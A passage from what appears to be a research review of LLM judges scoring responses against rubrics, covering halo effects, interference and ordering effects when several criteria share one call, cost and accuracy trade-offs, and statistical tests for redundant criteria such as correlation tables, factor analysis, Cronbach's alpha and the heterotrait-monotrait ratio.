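| | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
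| Human raters, in the same model as the judges | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Human raters, in a model of their own | 0.00–0.07 | 0.26 |

No judge had a higher halo score than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli thinks this matched comparison gives the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because he ran the check only after seeing the first result.

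The human halo scores are a reason for caution about both comparisons. The marks in the last two rows came from the same raters, yet their halo scores are far higher when the model includes the LLM judges. This is probably because 11 LLM judges outnumber two people, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the LLMs' marks. If a human rates an essay higher than the LLMs do, the difference appears in the residuals for every trait and looks like halo. When the model includes only the two people, the estimate comes from their own marks. The Brazilian results fit this explanation, since the human marks there had a halo score of 0.48 in a model with 12 LLM judges.

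If this is right, the matched comparison favours the LLM judges because it counts their shared impressions as quality, so it is weak evidence that they have less halo than people. Matching human raters on halo would also be a modest achievement, because even trained raters can show a lot of it.

### One call per criterion

A more informative comparison doesn't depend on human raters. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges rescore 125 of the Brazilian essays, this time with a separate call for each competency. The median halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Both conditions used the same essays, so the difference must come from how the judges scored them.

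Some of the fall could be due to random variation, much as mood may have affected Ito and Kashima's crowd workers. The main scoring runs used a temperature of 0.7, at which an LLM's answers vary from call to call. Random variation towards higher scores can therefore raise all five marks in a joint call, but only one mark in a separate call. Removing either kind of shared variation is useful for comparing an essay's marks on different competencies.

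The remaining 0.16 could come from content that the competencies share or from an impression that the judge forms even when it scores only one competency. Hu and colleagues' results make the second explanation credible, because their judges also scored one criterion per call. The test also doesn't show that the separate marks were more accurate, since halo can fall without ratings improving, as it did when human raters were trained to avoid rating errors.

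When Li and colleagues had judges look for flaws in role-play dialogues with all the criteria in one call, the number of flaws a judge reported levelled off at about 15, even when there were more. Judging one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws in dialogues that had none. These false reports make a judge harsher, but they don't necessarily add halo, because deducting about the same amount from every response leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged.

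### What counts as a failure?

Feuer and colleagues' 0.93 and Sunkavalli's 0.264 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean they disagree. The 0.93 probably comes from comparing whole models, which would include their real differences in ability. Sunkavalli's figure comes from comparing single essays after a statistical model has removed the effect of their general quality.

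Some criteria truly overlap, so correlated scores alone don't show that a judge has failed. A judge fails when something irrelevant to a criterion changes the score for it, as when a factual contradiction lowered GPT-3.5's scores for grammar. The separate-call test is also good evidence of a problem with joint scoring, though some of that problem may come from variation between runs rather than from the judge's general impression of the response. Feuer and colleagues' correlations don't show such a failure, because there is no estimate of how high they should have been.

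### Tests on newer judges

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with minimal edits in four domains. Some edits changed the quality being judged, and others changed only the style. When the judges were set to be similarly stable under style-only edits, they scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to real changes. They detected when a claim became broader more often than when it became more strongly committed. This resembles GPT-3.5's failure to detect sentences in the wrong order. A judge can therefore be very consistent while missing much of what a criterion is meant to measure.

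Another approach is to keep the response the same and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, and used Mistral-7B to reverse the meaning of the criteria. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses by Gemma and 32.2% for responses by LLaMA. Taken at face value, this means the judge's verdicts depended little on what the criteria meant.

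The true failure rate may be lower, because reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, a response that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but whether the verdict should change also depends on the response.

Haldar and colleagues examined the internal activity of two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while the models scored SummEval's summaries one criterion at a time. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Near the end of the network, they found 42 to 87 features per criterion that were more active either for summaries the experts had rated highly or for those they had rated poorly.

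Haldar and colleagues tested whether the criteria had different features by selecting each criterion's features twice, once from each half of the summaries. The two selections for the same criterion shared more features than selections for different criteria did. This is good evidence that the models do not represent all four criteria as one general idea of quality.

But the scores did not always reflect what the models represented. Gemma 3's fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A simple statistical model using only the fluency features reached 0.56. The rubric's wording may be partly responsible, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and all of SummEval's summaries are in lower case. If so, Gemma 3 penalised something the experts had ignored, which is a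 different problem from mixing fluency with another criterion.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested whether such internal differences control the score. They had an LLM damage 26 good English exam responses on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters checked the results. In each of 25 small models, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the original and damaged versions to get a "direction" for each criterion. In the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly separate. For example, those for grammar and the relevance of an argument had a similarity of −0.10, where 1 means identical.

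Huang and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along these directions while the models scored the damaged responses. If the criteria had separate effects, the direction for grammar should have raised the score of a response with damaged grammar more than the direction for vocabulary did. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and the researchers detected no advantage in any of the ten comparisons they could test reliably. This was true even of the seven models whose scores agreed best with the human raters.

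The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, so they are a poor guide to the judges that developers normally use. But their results show why finding distinct features in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 doesn't establish that those models score the criteria separately. A similar steering experiment on instruction-trained judges would test that directly.

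## Does a verdict change with the other criteria on the list?

When an LLM judge scores several criteria in one call, it reads the whole list before it gives its first verdict. The verdict on one criterion may then depend on which others are on the list, or on their order. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and defines it by a requirement that an ideal judge would meet:

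M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all lists R and R′ that contain r.

Here c is the conversation that ends with the response, and M(c, R)[r] is judge M's verdict on criterion r when it grades the response against list R. One of the lists may contain only r, so scoring r alone must also give the same verdict as scoring it with other criteria.

A judge can give the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria are on the list and still confuse one criterion with another. GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar scores for texts with conflicting facts even when grammar was the only criterion in the prompt. If it made that mistake regardless of which other criteria were listed, it would show halo but no interference. A judge that passed every response on every criterion would also give the same verdicts whatever the list.

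Interference can also occur without halo. In one example from the study, Qwen3-14B graded a response that filled a blank in a sentence with "business ethics management" and cited no source. In separate calls, it gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a joint call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The scores moved apart, whereas a general impression would have pulled them together. The total stayed at 10, so anyone who checked only totals would have missed the change.

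### Four ways to change the list

The study tests the requirement by keeping the response and one criterion fixed while changing the rest of the list:

- Adding criteria: compare the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict on it in a longer list.
- Taking subsets: compare verdicts from a short list with those from a longer list that contains it.
- Reordering: keep the same criteria but shuffle them.
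- Inserting irrelevant criteria: add criteria written for unrelated conversations.

Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, graded HealthBench responses on up to ten criteria each, both together and separately. The two methods gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria (kappa 0.775), but only 36% of responses received the same verdicts on all their criteria.

Those two figures fit together because small chances of a change compound. If each verdict had a 0.887 chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would stay the same is 0.887 to the tenth power, or about 0.30. The results for shorter lists follow this pattern closely:

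| Criteria on the list | Verdicts unchanged | Responses with every verdict unchanged | Expected if changes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 35.0% | 37.3% |

On HealthBench, adding one criterion changed verdicts about as often as adding seven. Longer lists did worse on whole responses mainly because they gave more chances for a change. The number of criteria mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose answers the judge scored on five levels. Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria on the list and 0.36 with eight.

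The researchers repeated an evaluation with different random seeds and rule out ordinary randomness because at least 98% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. At 98% per verdict, about 82% of responses with ten criteria would keep all their verdicts, far more than 36%. But the study's evaluations used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word and the seed has almost no effect. If the repeats did too, their high agreement is little evidence of how fragile the verdicts are.

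The other tests add to this doubt. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B kept 72.0% of its verdicts when the full list replaced separate calls, 74.0% when the order changed and 72.6% when irrelevant criteria joined the list. All three changes had a similar effect, so the verdicts may be sensitive to the prompt in general rather than to the other criteria. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning would have been a useful control. The HealthBench figures are also imprecise. The researchers set aside a tenth of their 500 responses for testing, so 36% is probably 18 responses out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 50%.

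### Training a judge to match its separate verdicts

The study also proposes a remedy that needs no human labels, because it uses the model's own separate judgements as the target for its joint ones. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, scores a response on the full list. It writes a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program cuts this text into segments and separates the analyses from the verdicts and formatting.
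3. A second copy of the model, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every point in the text, it gives the probability of each possible next word.
4. The student's own probabilities, which it gave with the full list in its prompt, move closer to the teacher's.
5. For the verdicts and formatting, the teacher sees the full list as well. Staying close to it here keeps the student from losing the output format. This part has a weight of 0.4, against 1 for the analyses.
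6. The teacher moves slightly towards the student: new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.

The criteria appear in random order at each step, and some lists include irrelevant ones. The training directly targets the reasoning about each criterion, on the assumption that the verdict will follow from it.

The table shows the percentage of responses where joint and separate scoring agreed on every verdict, before and after training. FLASK is a set of general instructions with three criteria per response.

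| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 → 34 | 22 → 59 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 38 | 23 → 52 | 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 → 36 | 25 → 42 | 41 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 18 | 12 → 34 | 24 → 41 |

Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench, where its agreement per criterion fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that the model was already fairly consistent and that yes-or-no verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores. This only partly explains the result, because Qwen3-14B started almost as high, at 87.4%, and reached 90.3% with the same kind of verdicts.

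A simpler method made verdicts about as consistent. The researchers joined Qwen3-14B's separate outputs into one long report and trained the model to reproduce it. On ResearchQA, 54% of responses then kept every verdict, compared with 52% under the more elaborate method, but the simpler training changed the model's original verdicts more. The elaborate method also loses part of the saving from joint scoring, because training makes the judges' output longer. Qwen3-32B's output for a HealthBench response grew from 466 tokens (words or parts of words) to 762.

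A model's joint verdicts can match its separate ones and still be wrong. The researchers compared verdicts on HealthBench with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts in joint scoring but only 72.9% in separate scoring. Training moved the joint verdicts closer to the separate ones, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. For the other three models, agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but the Qwen3-8B result is a good reason not to assume that separate verdicts are the right target. The researchers concede that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

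### The order of the criteria

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored SummEval's summaries on four criteria in one output. Moving coherence to a different place in the list changed GPT-4's coherence scores. The paper calls this anchoring, meaning that earlier scores influence later ones.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of criterion order more thoroughly, using six open models. The models scored summaries from SummEval on four criteria and 96 human-written stories from the HANNA collection on six, all on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers rotated the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position. They then used a Friedman test, which ranks each text's scores across positions and checks whether some positions tend to rank higher.

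The order of the criteria had a significant effect in 58 of the 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance. The gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points, and it reached 0.80 for one criterion when Qwen3.5-9B scored the summaries. These gaps compare the extremes of four or six positions, so moving a criterion one place would usually matter less. The judges also had to give scores without explanation, and judges that write an analysis first might behave differently. Still, this is much stronger evidence of an order effect than Kim found in human raters.

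If every response is graded with the same list in the same order, a constant shift, such as 0.3 added to every coherence score, doesn't change how models rank on coherence. But it could make coherence look like a model's strongest quality only because of where coherence appears on the list.

But the shifts varied. Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over 8 orders for the summaries and 12 for the stories, then compared the result with the same number of repeats of one fixed order. Averaging over orders raised the correlation with human ratings in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, significantly in six. A constant shift could not have affected these correlations. The largest increase was from 0.20 to 0.29, for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, with differences of at most 0.02.

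If it uses every order, this remedy takes twice as many calls as scoring each criterion separately, which removes the order altogether. Fewer orders may be enough. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the score options instead of the criteria, and for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

### Cost, consistency and accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* argues that separate calls need not be slow or expensive, because a program can send many at once and providers charge less for the parts of a prompt that repeat. Their *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured the difference by having three low-priced judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each grade 1,021 responses both ways. The responses came from nine sets with human labels and had 5,003 verdicts in total.

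| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate scoring | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of joint scoring | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Saving | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Verdicts that differed between joint and separate scoring | 23.3% | 10.9% | 22.4% |
| Verdicts that differed between two joint runs | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Change in accuracy with joint scoring, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
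| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Joint scoring cut the number of calls by 80%, from 5,003 to 1,021, but costs fell much less. Most of the cost came from the text the judges wrote, including their reasoning, and they still had to explain every verdict. The discount for repeated text also made separate calls cheaper. Without it, separate scoring with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint scoring, instead of 1.82 times. The saving from joint scoring tends to grow with the number of criteria. With Gemini, separate scoring cost 1.33 times as much on HealthBench, which had two criteria per response, and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten. DeepSeek's smaller saving may partly reflect which providers handled its calls, since at list prices the saving would have been 36%.

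The rows on changed verdicts cover about a tenth of the responses, which the judges scored jointly a second time, a control that the interference study needed. Rerun variation alone could account for more than half of the differences between joint and separate scoring. After subtracting it, the difference was 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. All three were statistically significant, but the joint runs came eight days after the separate ones, so a model update could explain some of the difference. Interference is probably real in these judges, but comparing the two modes without this control would have made it look at least twice as large.

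The changes had little effect on accuracy. Of the 27 comparisons between joint and separate scoring (three judges on nine sets), only four showed a significant difference. Joint scoring raised accuracy on learners' English essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, but lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to questions from a Reddit forum and Gemini's by 4.5 on replies from an AI assistant. Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

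Even those gains may come more from higher scores than from better judgement. Both judges scored the essays far too low in separate scoring, and joint scoring raised their scores. Luna's scores went from an average of 1.28 levels below the human labels to 1.05 below. But its accuracy on cohesion, where it had been most accurate, fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

Joint scoring did worse with weaker judges. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared joint scoring with scoring each criterion separately on medical and scientific answers, using a small judge (Qwen2.5-3B) and a larger one (GPT-OSS-20B). Joint scoring lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight. The small judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. The larger judge changed much less. The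 labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people, so errors shared among LLMs could affect the comparison.

The same judges also supplied rewards for training other models. This kind of training depends on differences in reward between responses to the same question, and joint scoring gave different responses identical rewards more often. Models trained with joint scoring did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons, but most differences were small.

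The largest losses occurred on long texts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested six judges against human labels on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and on records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400. With several criteria per call, accuracy on the reports changed only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. On the coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. Peng and colleagues suggest this happens because the judge has to search one long record for scattered evidence on several decisions. The test used only a fifth of their data, so the exact losses are uncertain, but all six judges are unlikely to have lost accuracy by chance.

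### When joint scoring may be preferable

For short responses and a capable judge, joint scoring is reasonable for comparing models on average. It costs less, and the evidence from human labels shows no general loss of accuracy. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Separate scoring is safer for diagnosing single responses, because a few changed verdicts can alter the diagnosis. It is also safer for studying how criteria correlate, because Sunkavalli found less halo with separate calls.

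The choice is harder for long responses, where scoring criteria separately costs the most and scoring them together loses the most accuracy. Peng and colleagues recommend scoring criteria in small batches or one at a time. Reordering the prompt might also help. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the response, so the discount for repeated text covered only the opening instructions, and almost every call to Luna was charged for the whole response again. Putting the response first would extend the discount to it, though this could affect the verdicts.

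Joint scoring could improve verdicts when criteria are easy to confuse. A judge given only "providing guidance" may count a clear next step as guidance and pass a reply such as "24 × 10 = ?". If actionability is on the same list, the judge could assign the next step to that criterion instead. None of these studies tested this directly. A test could score tutoring replies with guidance alone, with guidance and actionability together, and with guidance and an unrelated criterion, then compare all three sets of verdicts with human labels. If adding actionability improved accuracy and adding the unrelated criterion did not, that would be a reason to score guidance and actionability together.

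## How can one tell whether two criteria are redundant?

A criterion is redundant if a benchmark designer could drop it without losing information or changing decisions. Some criteria meet only one of these conditions, either because they add information that no decision uses or because they are easy to predict from the rest of the rubric but still change a few close decisions. Redundancy also depends on the responses being graded, since two criteria that always agree on poor responses may often disagree on good ones.

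The methods below are in rough order of strength. The weakest need only the rubric's text, while the strongest need graded responses and the rule that turns scores into decisions.

### Asking annotators and experts

The easiest method is to ask people who know the rubric whether any criteria repeat each other. In the pilot, MRBench's annotators looked for redundant criteria and named none, even though good labels cluster heavily in the same replies.

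Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, went further. For a benchmark of 70 management consulting tasks, they drafted seven general criteria plus extra ones for each type of task. An expert with more than 15 years in consulting then reviewed the draft, partly to remove overlapping judgements. Five criteria remained:

- data integrity: whether facts, figures and citations are accurate
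- analytical rigor: whether the reasoning is sound and deep enough
- relevance and focus: whether the report answers the question without filler
- execution precision: whether calculations and other requested operations are correct
- format and deliverability: whether the report is complete, readable and ready to use

Former consultants scored 210 reports by three AI research agents from 0 to 3 on each criterion. Every pair of criteria correlated, with coefficients from 0.45 to 0.74.

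The expert may have done the job well all the same, since reading definitions can't show which faults occur together.

Software can do part of this check. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, took 60 rubrics written by experts and had an LLM damage them in eight ways, one of which was to add near-duplicates of existing criteria. They then computed 17 measures of rubric quality. For one of these, a panel of five simulated experts votes on whether each criterion is essential:

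content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts. The ratio runs from −1 to 1. Adding duplicates left it largely unchanged, which makes sense because a copy of an essential requirement is essential too. A panel that votes only on importance will therefore miss redundancy.

Another measure did detect the duplicates. It compares the text of every pair of criteria and averages the similarity of the pairs that reach 0.8, where 1 means identical. Of the eight kinds of damage, only duplication changed this average. The measure is good for finding repeated wording in a long rubric, but it can't detect differently worded criteria whose scores rise and fall together.

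### Correlation tables

A correlation table shows how closely the scores on each pair of criteria move together. This is the table for the 210 consulting reports:

| | Data integrity | Analytical rigor | Relevance | Execution | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Analytical rigor | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
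| Execution | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Data integrity and execution overlap most, and data integrity and format overlap least. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 210 reports were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.67 to 0.80 for the highest correlation and 0.34 to 0.55 for the lowest. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider because the three agents worked on the same 70 tasks.

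A correlation of 0.74 is much harder to interpret. A halo effect may have raised it, because one consultant scored all five criteria for each report. A second consultant checked the scores but did not regrade the report from scratch.

Random error may also have lowered it. As Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, point out, two scores cannot be expected to correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. (Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error.) Dividing by that limit gives an estimate of the correlation without error:

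corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If both reliabilities were 0.8, for example, the correlation of 0.74 would rise to 0.93, and the two criteria would look nearly identical. The benchmark has no second set of grades to estimate reliability from, so the true correlation could be well above or well below 0.74.

A few complete failures can also raise every correlation in the table. Seven of the 70 reports by OpenAI's agent, o3-deep-research, had a zero on at least one criterion, and each criterion had seven zeros, so those seven reports must have scored zero on everything. If the other 203 reports averaged 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.45, adding these seven would raise the correlation to about 0.51. This overlap is real, but it isn't evidence about whether the criteria differ on reports that didn't fail completely.

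Two criteria can correlate because of how their scores are calculated. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scored models on several measures and found a correlation of 0.917 between correctness and a composite score. Some correlation was inevitable because correctness is part of the composite's formula. Correctness also correlated at 0.928 with consistency, which is how often three answers to the same question agree. Neither measure is part of the other's formula, but both relied on the same step for extracting the final answer. A designer can find the first kind of overlap by reading the definitions, but finding the second requires knowing how the scores were produced.

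### How many dimensions do five criteria have?

One number can summarise a correlation table. The effective number of dimensions is

k² / (sum of all squared entries of the correlation matrix),

where k is the number of criteria. The matrix includes the 1s on the diagonal and counts each pair twice. Five unrelated criteria would give 25/5, or 5. Five identical ones would give 25/25, or 1. The squared entries for the consulting benchmark add up to 12.28, so its five criteria have 25/12.28, or about 2.0, effective dimensions.

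Five criteria can have an effective number of about 2 for different reasons, so the number doesn't show that two criteria are enough. Five noisy copies of a single criterion, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the others, would give about 2.0. Five different criteria that share a general level of quality would give the same value if their correlations were also 0.6. Three identical criteria plus two other identical ones, with no correlation between the groups, would give 25/13, or about 1.9. A designer could keep one criterion in the first case and one from each group in the third, but might need all five in the second. A low effective number is a good reason not to treat five scores as five separate pieces of evidence, but it doesn't identify which criteria to drop.

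### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved qualities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. For ordinary numerical scores, the model is

score on criterion j = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + u.

Each f is a factor, each λ (a loading) is how strongly the score depends on that factor, and u is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. Exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes some of them at zero in advance, for example by assuming that fluency scores depend only on a fluency factor, and tests how well the resulting model fits the data.

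Asthana and colleagues suggest that their five criteria reflect two or three factors, and they plan a formal analysis. The table gives some support for two factors. The average correlation among data integrity, analytical rigor and execution is 0.69, and the correlation between relevance and format is 0.66. The average correlation between the two groups is 0.54. But the split is weak. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sums of the criteria with the most variation. The first component accounts for about 68% of the variation and the second for only 13%.

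The large first component could be real general quality, halo or both. Factor analysis starts from the same correlations as the table, so it can't separate these causes when one person gave all the scores. It also can't separate what is specific to a criterion from random error when there is only one score per criterion.

The method is more useful with several graders. Xiao and colleagues analysed the scores that SummEval's three experts gave on its four criteria. A model with one factor per criterion fit well, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.047 (0 is a perfect fit, and the usual limit is 0.05). But the coherence and relevance factors were highly correlated. A four-factor model can fit well even when two of its factors are nearly the same, so good fit is weak evidence that all four criteria are needed. Fitting a second model that merges the two factors would show how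 much the distinction improves the fit.

### Why Cronbach's alpha does not settle redundancy

Cronbach's alpha is a popular measure of how well a set of scores holds together:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k scores / variance of their total).

If the scores have equal variances, it depends only on k and on their average correlation r̄:

alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

The consulting criteria have an average correlation of 0.60, which gives an alpha of 0.88. This alpha doesn't show whether particular criteria are consistent or redundant, because averaging hides which pairs are closely correlated. Test designers might read it as consistency across the scale, and people worried about overlap as redundancy.

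Suppose that six criteria form two unrelated groups of three, with correlations of 0.9 within each group. The average correlation over the 15 pairs is 0.36, and alpha is 0.77. Six criteria that all correlate at 0.36 with one another have the same alpha, even though the first rubric contains four near-duplicates and the second contains none.

Alpha also depends on the responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows this with 210 artificial answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer stated a random selection of them, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, with an error rate of 4.72%. Alpha (called KR-20 for yes-or-no scores) was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

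A KR-20 of 0.52 doesn't show that the judge was unreliable, because a perfect judge would have produced nearly the same value. The near-match was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's error rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but the judge's errors clustered in the same answers, which made the verdicts more alike and raised KR-20 again. Halo effects can raise alpha in the same way.

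The same checklist could appear to overlap heavily on one set of answers and not at all on another, because KR-20 depends on how much the answers vary in overall quality. If all the answers are about equally good, whether an answer states one fact hardly correlates with whether it states another, and KR-20 is low. If some answers state nearly every fact and others almost none, KR-20 is high. In simulations with the error rate held constant, changing only this variation moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

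### Comparing criteria across graders

With a second grader, one can separate true overlap from halo. In the simple model of halo, weak overlap with strong halo and strong overlap with no halo produced the same correlation of 0.47. Suppose that two graders score every response and that their impressions are unrelated. In both cases, their scores on the same criterion correlate at 0.59 (1/1.7). One grader's score on guidance and the other's on actionability correlate at 0.18 (0.3/1.7) if overlap is weak and 0.47 (0.8/1.7) if it is strong. Dividing these correlations by 0.59 recovers the true correlations of 0.3 and 0.8.

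Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a general version of this comparison. Every trait (here, a criterion) is measured by every method (here, a grader), and one large table holds all the correlations. The correlation between two methods' scores for the same trait should pass three tests:

- It is clearly above zero.
- It is higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
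- It is higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

The last test is usually the hardest, because halo raises the correlations it has to beat.

Xiao and colleagues published such a table for the three SummEval experts. Of the 12 correlations to test, one for each criterion and pair of experts, eight pass all three tests. Consistency and relevance pass for every pair of experts, and fluency fails for every pair. Coherence fails once, because the first and third experts' coherence scores correlate at 0.69, while the first expert's coherence scores correlate at 0.72 with the third expert's relevance scores.

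LLM-based scores did worse. Xiao and colleagues found that a GPT-4 metric meant to measure coherence correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence scores but at 0.75 with both their fluency scores and their relevance scores.

Results for individual criteria are more informative than an overall pass rate. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the three tests to six personality traits of LLMs that simulate users, each measured in three ways. Of the 360 comparisons on its main dataset, 99% passed the first test, 79% the second and 71% the third, and 68% passed all three. On two other datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity passed the two harder tests only about 30% to 65% of the time. A designer with these results could re-examine only those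 two traits.

### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, turned the comparison into one number for each pair of traits, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT):

HTMT = average correlation between scores on A and scores on B / √(average correlation among scores on A × average correlation among scores on B).

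The numerator measures how closely scores on the two criteria move together, and the denominator measures how consistent the scores within each criterion are. A ratio near 1 means that scores on A match scores on B about as well as they match other scores on A. Researchers often use 0.85 as a warning level, as Feuer and colleagues did for Arena-Hard Auto.

The three experts' coherence scores have an average correlation of 0.763 with one another, and so do their relevance scores. The nine correlations between coherence and relevance scores average 0.654, so the ratio is 0.654/0.763, or 0.86. The same calculation for every pair of criteria gives:

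| Pair | Average correlation between the two | HTMT |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Coherence and relevance | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Coherence and relevance have the highest raw correlation, and Xiao and colleagues single out this pair. The ratio puts fluency and relevance slightly ahead. The experts agreed poorly on fluency, with an average correlation of only 0.52, so a correlation of 0.56 between fluency and relevance is high by comparison. This may mean that fluency overlaps with relevance, or that the experts had no clear shared idea of fluency and scored something else instead. It would be sensible to rewrite the definition of fluency before dropping the criterion.

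The numerator of each ratio uses nine correlations, three of which compare the same expert's scores on both criteria. Those three can include that expert's halo. Without them, the ratio is 0.85 for coherence and relevance and 0.90 for fluency and relevance. Individual experts' impressions therefore explain little of the overlap, though the ratios could still reflect an impression that all three experts shared.

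These ratios have other weaknesses. The correlations appear to be system-level, over the average scores of 17 summarisation models, so they may overstate the overlap in single summaries. Xiao and colleagues also used Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two sets of scores rank two models in the same order and tends to be lower than Pearson's. If the scores followed a bell curve, converting to Pearson's correlation would raise the two highest ratios to about 0.92 and 0.94, so a strict cut-off at 0.85 makes little sense here.

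HTMT also assumes that every measure reflects its criterion equally strongly. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) consider this unlikely in most studies and offer a version that uses geometric averages instead of ordinary ones. The difference is small for the two closest pairs, with ratios of 0.86 and 0.87.

Using different graders matters more than choosing between the two versions. Feuer and colleagues treated a single judge's scores on different questions as the separate measures, so the judge's impression of a model could raise all of them. In the example with weak overlap and strong halo, the ratio from one grader would be 0.53 instead of the true 0.3.

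### Edits that change one quality only

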